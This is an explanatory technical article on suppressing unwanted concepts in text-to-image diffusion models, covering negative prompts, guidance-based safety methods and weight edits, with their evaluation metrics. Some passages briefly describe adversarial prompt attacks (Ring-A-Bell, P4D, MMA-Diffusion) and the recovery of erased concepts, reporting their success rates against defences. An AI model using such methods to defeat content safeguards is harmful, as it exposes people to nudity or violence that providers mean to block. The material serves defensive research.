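# Suppressing concepts in text-to-image models through the prompt and its embedding

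## How a prompt steers an image, and where a concept can be suppressed

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. Much of the research on suppression uses early versions of Stable Diffusion, which appeared in 2022 and is the best-known model whose weights anyone can download. Text-to-image models learn from enormous collections of captioned images from the web, so they can produce things that someone may not want in an image, such as nudity, gore, a living painter's style, a real person's face, or a car in a street scene that should be empty. The target concept is the object, style, person or kind of content that should stay out of the image.

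There are two broad ways to keep a concept out of an image. A weight edit changes the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, so that the model draws the concept badly or not at all. A text-side method leaves the image model's parameters alone and works on the text that steers it. Text-side methods take little compute, and an operator can apply them to one request and drop them for the next. How well they can suppress a concept depends on how the text influences the image.

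### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "a street at night" has four. The software adds a start marker before the tokens and end-of-text markers after them to fill 77 positions, the fixed length that the text encoder accepts. In version 1, that encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It turns each position into a vector of 768 numbers. The resulting 77 by 768 table is the text embedding, and it is the only part of the prompt's information that the image network receives.

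The padding in that table also holds information about the prompt. In CLIP's text encoder, each position draws only on itself and the positions before it. The vector for "street" therefore reflects "a street" but not the night, which comes later in the prompt, while the 72 end-of-text embeddings follow the last word and can carry the meaning of the whole prompt. Changing only the vector of an unwanted word leaves traces of that word in every later position, and one family of text-side methods starts from this problem.

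Latent diffusion models generate an image in a compressed space. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder that shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand it again with little loss. In Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512-by-512-pixel image is a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell. Generation starts from a latent of random noise. A second network, the U-Net, predicts the noise in the latent, and the sampler removes some of the predicted noise. This cycle repeats, typically around 50 times, and then the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into an image.

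Text enters at every one of those steps, through the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) places them at four resolutions, from 64 cells a side down to 8. In each layer three learned matrices do the work. One turns every region of the half-finished image into a query, $Q$. The other two turn every vector of the text embedding into a key, $K$, and a value, $V$. The layer then computes

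$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax gives each region a set of weights over the 77 text positions, adding up to one, and the region receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of values. One can plot the weights as a map for each word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) does so for "bear" and "bird" in Google's Imagen model, showing which parts of the picture each word steers.

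Concepts can also enter an image through the self-attention layers, in which image regions draw information from each other. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar images of cars made from different prompts. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the word "car" was in the prompt, while self-attention contributed car features either way. A prompt for a street at night may well produce cars without mentioning them, and a method that acts on the text then has no word to suppress.

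Later models vary the design. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, added a second text encoder and widened the text input to cross-attention, so an edit written for a table of 77 by 768 numbers no longer fits without changes. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, point out that Flux, a newer family, has no separate cross-attention layers. Its text and image tokens instead attend to one another inside shared layers, so the paper goes too far in also calling Flux attention-free.

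### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely, and nearly all practical systems exaggerate the prompt's influence. The standard technique comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained a single network to predict noise both with a description and without one, simply by discarding the description at random in some fraction of the training examples. At generation time the network runs twice per step. Write $e_{\text{prompt}}$ for the noise it predicts with the prompt and $e_{\text{empty}}$ for the noise it predicts with an empty one. The sampler then uses neither alone, but

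$$(1+w)\,e_{\text{prompt}} - w\,e_{\text{empty}}$$

with $w$ setting the strength. Many later papers, among them *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), write the same thing as

$$e_{\text{empty}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

which is easier to picture: start from the prediction without a prompt and walk $s$ times the distance towards the prediction with one. Multiplying out gives $s\,e_{\text{prompt}} + (1-s)\,e_{\text{empty}}$. Setting $s = 1+w$ turns the second coefficient into $-w$, and the two formulas coincide. A guidance scale of 7.5 in the second notation is therefore 6.5 in the first. At $s=1$ there is no exaggeration, at $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and a negative $s$ moves the image away from the prompt.

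At $s=7.5$, a common setting, the empty prompt's prediction has a weight of $-6.5$. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt, so its prediction gets that weight instead.

### Where a text-side method can act

The earliest point to suppress a concept is before the prompt reaches the encoder, when a person or a language model can delete, replace or add words. This works on any model, including one behind a company's interface, and anybody can inspect the edited prompt. But deleting bad words does little by itself. For *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gathered 4,703 real prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and an automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of them.

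The next place to suppress a concept is the text embedding, between the encoder and the U-Net. A method can weaken, remove or shift a direction of meaning there without finding a sentence that expresses the change. It needs access to the pipeline's internals, and it relies on the target concept occupying an identifiable part of the embedding's 59,136 numbers.

The last place where a concept can be suppressed is the guidance term, where a negative prompt replaces the empty prompt. Schramowski and colleagues' Safe Latent Diffusion is similar, but it keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction, made from a written list of unwanted content such as "hate, harassment, violence". It subtracts that prediction only at the latent entries where the user's prompt seems to be leading towards the listed content, and usually only after the first few steps, to preserve the composition.

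### Weight edits

ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the usual example of erasure by fine-tuning, that is, by further training. It needs no images, only the name of the target concept $c$. Gandikota and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy. At each training step the copy in training produces a partly denoised image for the prompt $c$. The frozen model then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with $c$ and once without a prompt, and the two predictions combine into a target,

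$$e_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(e_{c} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

The trained copy, given $c$, learns to output this target. The target is the guidance formula with $s=-\eta$, so ESD uses 1,000 small updates to train into the weights the kind of push away from a concept that guidance can apply at generation time. A variant called ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. It suits artists' styles because it erases Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net and acts regardless of the prompt's wording. This suits nudity, but when used to erase Van Gogh, it also removes some of his style from images in other painters' styles. Increasing $\eta$ removes more of the concept but does more damage to other images. With $\eta=1$, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered recognition accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%; with $\eta=10$, the figures were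 92% and 34%.

UCE, for Unified Concept Editing, does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the two cross-attention matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. Let $W_0$ be such a matrix and $W$ its replacement. For every concept $c_i$ in the set $E$ of concepts to erase, the editor picks a harmless substitute $c_i^*$ ("art" for a named artist, the empty prompt for "nudity"), and also lists a set $P$ of concepts $c_j$ that should stay as they are. The new matrix should treat $c_i$ as the old one treated $c_i^*$, and should treat $c_j$ as before:

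$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} W_0c_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{c_j \in P} W_0c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The UCE edit takes less than a minute. It handled 100 artists at once with little loss of general quality, but at 500 the model broke down. Of the weight edits, UCE is the most similar to a text-side method because it changes how the image network uses certain text vectors. But the change is saved in the model file and affects every prompt.

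Both methods are still standard baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses them, training ESD-x for 200 updates per concept at ten times the original learning rate. The settings behind results labeled "ESD" therefore vary from paper to paper.

Retraining the text encoder is also a weight edit, although it acts on text. AdvUnlearn, for instance, takes ESD's objective and trains against prompts built to defeat it. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn's developers tried different parts of the model and found that erasing in the text encoder held up best against attack. Retraining produces a new encoder file, whereas a text-side method leaves the encoder unchanged and alters its output for one request.

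Surveys draw this line in different places. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and inference-time intervention. It counts retraining CLIP as fine-tuning, and it divides the inference-time methods into changes to guidance, edits of the embedding and rewriting of the prompt by a language model, which are the three places described above. Xie and colleagues sort first by whether a method acts on the text encoder, the cross-attention or the U-Net. Their text-encoder group therefore includes both methods that retrain the encoder and methods that only adjust its output. This grouping is sensible for studying where meaning sits in the model, but less helpful for judging whether a safeguard will remain after the model is released.

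### Who wants the concept gone

Papers on suppression often move between two different situations. In the cooperative one, a user wants something left out, such as cars from a street or glasses from a portrait. The user will rephrase, try again and discard failures, and has no reason to work around the method, so a technique that succeeds four times in five is already useful. In the adversarial situation, a provider wants to prevent an image that the user is trying to get, and the user may need only one success in a hundred attempts.

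What the user controls then matters more than the average success rate. On a hosted service, the user can choose only the words, and the provider can apply an embedding edit or a guidance term that outsiders cannot remove. If the user has downloaded the model, removing a text-side method may only require deleting a line of code. Gandikota and colleagues base their case for ESD on this point, noting that users easily disabled the image filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion. They argue that a concept erased from the weights stays erased even for someone who has the weights. That claim was too confident, because Kim and Qi list several attacks that have recovered erased concepts from edited models, some by searching for an embedding that still evokes them. A weight edit is harder to switch off than a text-side method, but it can still be bypassed.

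A provider's use of a tool can also interfere with the user's. Schramowski and colleagues object to negative prompts as a safety measure partly because users can't use the negative prompt for their own purposes if the provider has already filled it.

Some unwanted images fit neither situation because nobody asked for them. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "[country] body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. For Japan, more than 75% of the images showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. In such cases the user may welcome the provider's intervention, so a method can help a lot even if it has no resistance to attack.

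### How papers measure suppression

The most common test set, I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), mostly measures this kind of failure, in which the concept appears without being asked for. Its 4,703 prompts come from *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Schramowski and colleagues searched Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and images, with 26 keywords covering seven categories such as violence, self-harm and sexual content, and kept up to 250 prompts per keyword. The set's great strength is that real users wrote the prompts. But those users were not trying to defeat any defence, so a good result on I2P is weak evidence that a defence will work against people who are.

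Two automatic classifiers usually judge the images. Q16 flags inappropriate content in general, and NudeNet detects exposed body parts. Schramowski and colleagues made ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. They call the share of such images the inappropriate probability, which was 39% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Q16 tends to flag too many images. They put its false-positive rate at roughly the level that remained under their strongest setting, 9% overall, so differences between methods that score near that level may mean nothing. The classifiers also reflect one particular view of what is offensive, which Schramowski and colleagues stress varies with culture and context.

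Counts of NudeNet detections look more concrete, but they are useful mainly for comparisons within a single table. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), with the same model and prompts and a detection threshold of 0.6, reports 646 detections of exposed body parts. Each of the 796 images has at least one detection, so under equal settings the number of detections could not be lower than the number of images. Percentage reductions also vary between papers. In the ESD paper, ESD-u cuts the 796 images to 134, a fall of 83%; the UCE paper, which has the same first author and uses the same prompts and detector, reports a fall of 64% for ESD-u. Differences in thresholds, random seeds or the choice of body parts presumably explain the gap.

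For objects, researchers use an image classifier or a detection score, which is an object detector's confidence that the object is in the picture. Both can mistake partial removal for success, or the reverse. ESD, for example, sometimes removed only the crosses from churches and the ribs from parachutes. A standard classifier recognised only 15.6% of the unedited model's cassette players, so a low score for them after erasure is weak evidence that erasure worked. Both surveys use the term "erasure success rate" for the share of images in which a classifier *still* finds the erased concept, so a lower rate is better.

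The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that still produce the target concept. Some attacks use the diffusion model itself to search for such prompts. Others need only a text encoder; Ring-A-Bell, for example, runs a genetic algorithm over text embeddings. A low rate shows resistance to the attack tested, but not to an attacker who knows the defence and builds prompts against it. Errors by the classifier that decides what counts as a success also distort the rate. The rate doesn't measure image quality, so a defence that made every image unrecognisable would score perfectly.

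That is why papers also report how much suppression degrades images for harmless prompts, usually captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, as the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two. Papers report it on different scales. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, the ESD paper gives 0.159, the UCE paper gives 31.3, and Schramowski and colleagues give a distance of 0.75, for which lower is better. The measure is coarse, and because Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to encode prompts, the score may miss the same details of a prompt that the model misses.

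The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, concerns realism. A classifier network extracts features from a large set of generated images and a set of real ones, and FID compares their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated, and a lower FID is better. Because FID compares whole sets of images, it does not show whether any single image has changed or still fits its prompt. It can also improve after erasure. ESD-u lowered it from 14.50 to 13.68, and Gandikota and colleagues suggest this may be because COCO contains no nudity. FID does not track people's preferences either. Under the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, it worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, yet 63.6% of users in a study rated the images at least as good as the originals.

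Neither score measures much of the effect on related concepts, such as other Impressionists after the removal of Van Gogh. Some papers therefore test related concepts separately, which Xie and colleagues call locality. Others use LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the images that the original and altered models produce from the same prompt and starting noise. After Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists with UCE, the images were about as realistic as before (FID moved only from 14.49 to 15.09) but looked different from the originals (LPIPS was 0.30, against 0.05 after erasing a single artist).

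## Negative prompts in Stable Diffusion

Someone who wants a portrait without glasses will probably start by writing "without glasses" in the prompt, but the model will often draw them anyway. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the example "A gentleman with a cane from the 1800s without a mustache", for which Stable Diffusion is almost certain to draw a mustache.

The problem comes mostly from the text encoder. CLIP learned from captions that rarely mention what a photograph lacks. *NEGATE* (Kang and Lin, 2026) cites tests in which models like CLIP were largely insensitive to word order and the relations between words, and others in which they did much worse on queries containing a negation. The embedding of "a man without glasses" therefore probably resembles that of "a man with glasses", and the cross-attention layers receive a vector for "glasses" in both cases.

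Leaving the word out may not help either, because the model associates some subjects with the unwanted object. *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* measures how much adding "with glasses" after a subject changes the cross-attention keys computed from the end-of-text embedding. The relative change was 1.04 for "man" but only 0.64 for "Steve Jobs", which suggests that the embedding of the name already includes some of the meaning of "glasses".

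A negative prompt is text, entered in a second box, that describes what to keep out of the image. The technique came from practitioners' software in 2022, and the Delta Vector paper notes that no paper proposed it, although it is the most widely used way to suppress content. The developer of AUTOMATIC1111, a popular web interface for Stable Diffusion, explains the method in the program's documentation and claims to have been the first to use it, as far as they know. It requires changing one line of code and uses none of the main prompt's 75 tokens. Users quickly adopted it to remove common deformities such as extra limbs.

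### What the substitution does

Putting the negative prompt's prediction $e_{\text{neg}}$ where the guidance formula had $e_{\text{empty}}$ gives

$$e_{\text{neg}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{neg}})$$

It is easier to see the effect after rearranging this so that the empty prompt reappears:

$$e_{\text{empty}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}}) - (s-1)(e_{\text{neg}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

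The first two terms are ordinary guidance. The last term subtracts the direction that leads from a blank prompt to the target concept, which pushes the image away from that concept. Its strength is always $s-1$, whether or not the concept is present in the image, and the user cannot increase it without also increasing the influence of the main prompt.

An example with two numbers instead of the latent's 16,384 shows the consequences. Let the first number stand for "portrait" and the second for "glasses", let the empty prompt predict $(0, 0)$, and let $s = 7.5$. The prompt "a photo of Steve Jobs" predicts $(1, 0.4)$, because the name brings some glasses with it. Ordinary guidance multiplies this to $(7.5, 3)$, so the portrait will have glasses. If the negative prompt "glasses" predicts $(0, 1)$, the result is

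$$7.5\,(1, 0.4) - 6.5\,(0, 1) = (7.5, -3.5)$$

The portrait is intact and the glasses are gone, but the push has overshot zero. For a subject who wears no glasses, $(1, 0)$, it would overshoot further, to $(7.5, -6.5)$, even though there was nothing to remove.

The example so far assumes that "glasses" has nothing to do with portraits. But photographs of glasses often show them on a face, so a more realistic prediction for the negative prompt might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then

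$$7.5\,(1, 0.4) - 6.5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, -2.2)$$

The subtraction still removes the glasses, but it also reduces the portrait's strength by more than half. It removes wanted content wherever the two prompts overlap.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

The effect of a negative prompt depends heavily on timing, even though the formula is the same at every step. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang et al., 2024) examines this in Stable Diffusion 2 by plotting cross-attention maps for individual words over the 30 steps used to generate each image. For a picture of a woman, the attention for "glasses" settled on her head within the first four steps when the word was in the main prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt.

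The delay occurs because the network makes its two predictions separately from the same latent, and guidance combines them only through subtraction. The negative prompt "glasses" does not mention a woman, so its attention cannot focus on a face until the main prompt has produced one.

To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues divided the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related word in the main prompt, such as "woman" when the negative word was "glasses". They averaged this ratio over ten pairs of prompts and ten random seeds. For nouns, the ratio began near 1, peaked at about step 5 and fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off at around step 10, when there was an object for the adjective to describe.

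The proposed explanation for the removal is that once the negative prompt's attention is on the object, its prediction contains the same object in the same place as the main prompt's prediction, so the subtraction cancels it. In one successful removal of a potted plant, attention reached the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed attempt, it arrived at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and only fine details changed. A few pictures like these illustrate the hypothesis but are hardly enough to prove it.

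Starting early can backfire. Ban and colleagues found a portrait that had no glasses under the main prompt alone, but acquired them when "glasses" served as a negative prompt for the first three steps only. They attribute this to two effects:

- The *inducing effect* arises because the early latent is almost featureless. Subtracting a tower-shaped pattern from a uniform background leaves a tower-shaped mark, much as adding one would. The main prompt's prediction, which also pulls the latent towards natural-looking images, then starts to pull towards a real tower. In a test with five pairs of prompts and ten seeds, the main prompt's prediction did contain more of the object when the negative prompt was active.
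- The *momentum effect* is the tendency of the predicted noise to keep its direction from one step to the next. If the negative prompt stops after a few steps, the pull towards the object continues with nothing to oppose it.

The evidence for momentum is that consecutive predictions have a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% over the first 25 steps. This evidence is weak because the latent changes little in a single step, and any smooth sampling process would produce a high similarity.

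In practice, it is better to start the negative prompt a few steps into generation than at the first step. For one pair of prompts, a negative prompt that began at the first step needed about ten steps to remove the object, while one that began at the sixth needed about four. No amount of negative prompting removed the object if it began after step 11. Ban and colleagues chose to apply the negative prompt from step 5 to step 15, and tested this window on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, with five seeds per caption. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to name an object in each generated picture, then generated the picture again with that object as the negative prompt.

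According to GPT-4V, the window removed the object in 54% of cases, compared with 63% for a negative prompt at every step. Human judges gave figures of 65% and 80%. (The paper's caption assigns the two columns the other way round, but the ratios printed beside them fit only this reading.) The window also kept the picture closer to the original in 83% of GPT-4V's comparisons and 88% of the human ones. It therefore suits a user who likes a picture and wants one object gone, but not a provider trying to keep nudity out. For the provider, it also matters that even a negative prompt at every step left the object in at least a fifth of the images.

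### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion adapts the idea for providers. Schramowski and colleagues took their list of unwanted content from the content policies of commercial image generators. It has 20 entries, ranging from "hate" and "nudity" to "theft" and "vandalism". Let $e_S$ be the noise that the network predicts with this list as its prompt. The sampler uses

$$e_{\text{empty}} + s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}} - \gamma)$$

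where the safety term is

$$\gamma = \mu\,(e_S - e_{\text{empty}}) + s_m\nu$$

The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for every entry of the latent. Where $e_{\text{prompt}} - e_S$ is below a threshold $\lambda$, it is

$$\mu = \min(1,\; s_S\,|e_{\text{prompt}} - e_S|)$$

and elsewhere it is zero. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a cap that prevents artifacts, and only "min" provides one.) The scale $s_S$ is so large that most entries below the threshold reach the cap. With $s_S = 1000$, a difference of 0.001 is enough.

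The threshold only loosely identifies the entries where the prompt is heading towards unsafe content. The comparison uses the signed difference, so an entry also qualifies if the prompt's value is far below that of the unsafe list.

Two further parts control the timing. The safety term stays at zero for a warm-up of $\delta$ steps. Meanwhile the momentum $\nu$ keeps a running average of the safety terms,

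$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta\nu_t + (1-\beta)\gamma_t$$

and it builds up even during the warm-up. If a large unsafe area forms in those steps, the correction that follows is stronger. Momentum scales $s_m$ above 0.5 tended to produce visible artifacts.

Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings, on the grounds that an artist and a four-year-old need different ones. They compared them on I2P with unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with an ordinary negative prompt containing the same list:

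| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | Inappropriate probability | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% | not reported |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

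The Weak setting removes superficial blood splatters but leaves serious injuries. With prompts for nudity, Medium tends to add something like a bikini, and Strong and Max add progressively more clothing.

Schramowski and colleagues state that negative prompting works less well than Safe Latent Diffusion. That holds for Strong and Max, but the negative prompt clearly beat Weak and was level with Medium. The formulas for Max and a negative prompt are also similar. Max has a threshold of 1, so nearly every entry qualifies. Its $\mu$ is close to 1 almost everywhere, and it has no warm-up. Apart from momentum, Max therefore subtracts $s$ times the unsafe direction, while a negative prompt subtracts it $s-1$ times. Schramowski and colleagues observe that the two often change images in similar ways. Their method's main advantage is finer control in the settings below Max. It is unclear how much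 image quality that control saves, because they did not measure FID for the negative prompt.

Averages also hide how often the worst prompts produce inappropriate images. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that, for the worst prompt in a random batch of 25, 96% of images would be inappropriate without protection, 72% under Strong and still 60% under Max, although false alarms from the Q16 classifier inflate all three figures. The method did better against unrequested nudity. In the "[country] body" experiment, Strong lowered the average share of nude images to about 9%, and the share for Japan to 12%.

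*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against adversarial prompts for nudity, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a collection of these prompts called P4D, 79% of attacks succeeded against Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting, compared with 85% against the undefended model and 34% against a fixed negative prompt. The negative prompt contained seven terms, all about nudity and sex. If Safe Latent Diffusion kept its general list of 20 terms, the choice of words may account for part of the gap between the two defences.

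### Adjusting the push to the image

Several later methods try to subtract only as much as the image requires. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* treats the constant strength of a negative prompt as a crude approximation. Even on a one-dimensional toy problem, where the correct answer is computable, constant strength missed the intended distribution entirely. The paper instead estimates the probability $p$ that the developing image belongs to the unwanted class, and scales the negative prompt's strength by $p/(1-p)$. Choi and colleagues object that this ratio grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1. In their tests with open-ended text prompts, however, $p$ stayed low, so the negative prompt had a negligible effect until they raised a temperature setting, which damaged harmless images.

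Their own method, Concept Removal Guidance, replaces the probability with a comparison of distances. At each step it computes

$$\|e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}}\|^2 - \|e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{neg}}\|^2$$

which is large when the main prompt's prediction is far from the blank one and close to that of the unwanted concept. The method adds this up over the steps so far and gives extra weight to the current step, as a forecast of the finished image. While the total is under a threshold, guidance continues as normal. Above it, the method subtracts the unwanted direction in proportion to the excess.

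This lowered the attack success rate on P4D from the negative prompt's 34% to 3%, and on another collection, MMA-Diffusion, from 45% to 16%. Harmless images also stayed closer to those of the unprotected model: the FID between the two sets was 36, compared with 52 for the negative prompt. When the target was violence, 25% to 30% of attacks succeeded, compared with 63% to 76% for a negative prompt. In a test of removing Van Gogh's style from paintings, thirty people recognised the style in 84% of the unprotected model's images, 38% of those made with a negative prompt and 26% of those made with Concept Removal Guidance. But all the attack prompts came from existing collections, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that prompts designed against their method might still succeed.

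NEGATE imposes a similar limit in text-to-video generation, where Kang and Lin wanted models to obey sentences such as "a person holding a phone but not using it". A parser extracts the negated part of the sentence, and the network makes a third prediction from it. Write $\delta = s\,(e_{\text{prompt}} - e_{\text{empty}})$ for the ordinary guidance and $a = e_{\text{neg}} - e_{\text{empty}}$ for the negated direction. NEGATE requires $a \cdot \delta \le b$, an upper bound on how far guidance may go in that direction. If the guidance exceeds the bound, the smallest sufficient correction is

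$$\delta^* = \delta - \frac{\max(0,\; a\cdot\delta - b)}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

An ordinary negative prompt also subtracts a multiple of $a$, but the multiple is always $s-1$.

In the Steve Jobs example, with $b = 0$ and "glasses" at $(0, 1)$, NEGATE turns $(7.5, 3)$ into $(7.5, 0)$, whereas the negative prompt overshot to $-3.5$ in the second coordinate. NEGATE changes nothing for a subject without glasses. But when "glasses" overlaps with "portrait", at $(0.6, 0.8)$, the result is about $(3.4, -2.5)$, which loses slightly more of the portrait than the negative prompt did. The bound keeps NEGATE from pushing further than needed, but it cannot separate two concepts whose directions overlap.

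The bound also tightens over time, falling from the first step's value of $a\cdot\delta$, which permits nearly everything, to zero by the end. This agrees with the timing study and with the warm-up in Safe Latent Diffusion, since suppression in the earliest steps mostly disturbs the layout.

Kang and Lin tested NEGATE on Mochi, an open video model, using a benchmark that covers eight kinds of negation. A multimodal language model judged whether each video violated the negated condition. Violations fell from 36% to 23% with NEGATE, and to 30% when the bound did not change over time. A negative prompt made from the same extracted phrase raised them to 42%. This increase is weak evidence about removing simple objects, because the benchmark includes double negatives such as "a stage that is not unlit". An object detector's confidence that the negated objects were visible was lowest with the negative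 prompt. The judging model also received the negated phrase from NEGATE's own parser, so it could not penalise parsing errors, although a study with 50 participants also favoured NEGATE.

Kang and Lin did not test NEGATE in Stable Diffusion, and none of this establishes how well it would work there. Kang and Zwicker (2026) caution more generally in *TPD* that limiting the guidance at one step does not guarantee what the finished video will show, because the remaining steps and the model's abilities also affect it.

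### The case for negative prompts, and the objections

The best argument for the plain negative prompt is that it achieves a lot with no training and no added computation. Safe Latent Diffusion, Concept Removal Guidance and NEGATE all need a third run of the network at each step. The negative prompt also lets a user change the target concept from one image to the next.

A negative prompt more than halved the inappropriate probability on I2P. In Choi and colleagues' tests, it let through 34% of the P4D attacks, close to the 30% for UCE but more than twice the 15% for ESD. Its FID against the unprotected model's images was 52, while the five weight edits in the comparison scored between 53 and 67. These scores come from only 1,000 images, and the negative prompt had its own adjustable weight in place of the usual $s-1$, but they don't support the idea that editing the weights alters harmless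 images less. Researchers routinely use negative prompts as a baseline for embedding edits and prompt rewriting. A negative prompt can also be added to a model with edited weights, but not to one that runs without the second prediction.

However, negative prompts also damage the rest of the picture. The Delta Vector paper compared images before and after suppression for ten pairs, such as a camera and its lens or a bicycle and its pedals, using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Negative prompts scored 0.53. SEGA, a method that keeps the empty prompt and applies a separate push only where the unwanted concept's signal is strongest, scored 0.75. Some change is unavoidable when an object disappears, but the gap suggests that much of the change from a negative prompt is unnecessary. This may not matter to a user making a new picture, but it matters a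 great deal to someone who wants the same picture minus one object, or to a provider whose safeguard runs on every request, including harmless ones.

The choice of words is harder to fix. Choi and colleagues list it among the limitations of their method, which depends on a well-chosen negative prompt, as the plain technique does. A longer list may not be safer, because the encoder turns the whole list into one embedding and the network makes a single prediction from it. *When Safety Collides* (2026) finds that the directions for different kinds of harmful content can partly oppose one another, and that merging their keywords into one direction considerably weakens the individual categories.

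For example, suppose that violence corresponds to the direction $(1, 0)$ and nudity to $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and that a list naming both produces their average, $(0.2, 0.4)$. The component of this average along either direction is 0.2, a fifth of what a list with only that category would give. Real encoders do not simply average, so the true loss could be smaller or larger. It may also change during generation, since *When Safety Collides* also finds that the conflicts shift from step to step. Giving each category its own prediction would avoid the merging but would add another run of the network per category at every step.

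## Negative prompts in few-step and transformer models

A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so it needs a model that makes a second prediction at every step. Many newer models don't make one because they have been distilled, which usually removes the second prediction. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a slower teacher model's results with less computation.

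### What distillation removes

FLUX.1-dev, an open model from the company Black Forest Labs, went through guidance distillation. It predicts a velocity $v$, the direction of travel between noise and image, where early Stable Diffusion predicts noise, but the arithmetic of guidance is the same. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) describes the model's single output as

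$$v_{\text{FLUX}}(\text{prompt}, w) \approx v_{\text{empty}} + w\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{empty}})$$

The guidance strength $w$ is now an input to the network, which never computes the terms on the right separately. *Reflective Flow Sampling Enhancement* (2026) notes that this rules out many techniques that adjust the balance between the two predictions. The standard negative prompt also needs both predictions.

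A user can still run FLUX-dev twice per step and subtract one output from the other. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this on a single A6000 GPU raised the time per image from 25.6 to 50.4 seconds. The unwanted concept was absent from 71% of images, up from 14% without a negative prompt, but image quality fell from 4.73 to 3.91 on a five-point scale.

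Step distillation, which reduces the number of steps to between one and eight, causes worse trouble. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, explain why by rewriting guidance in terms of the finished images that the two predictions imply:

$$x^+ + \phi\,(x^+ - x^-)$$

Here $x^+$ is the prediction from the main prompt, $x^-$ is the prediction from the negative prompt, and $\phi$ is the strength. In a model that takes dozens of steps, $x^+$ and $x^-$ stay similar because each step computes both from the same half-finished picture. A one-step model computes both from pure noise, so they can be two complete pictures with different layouts. Subtracting one from the other blends them, and no later step can correct the result.

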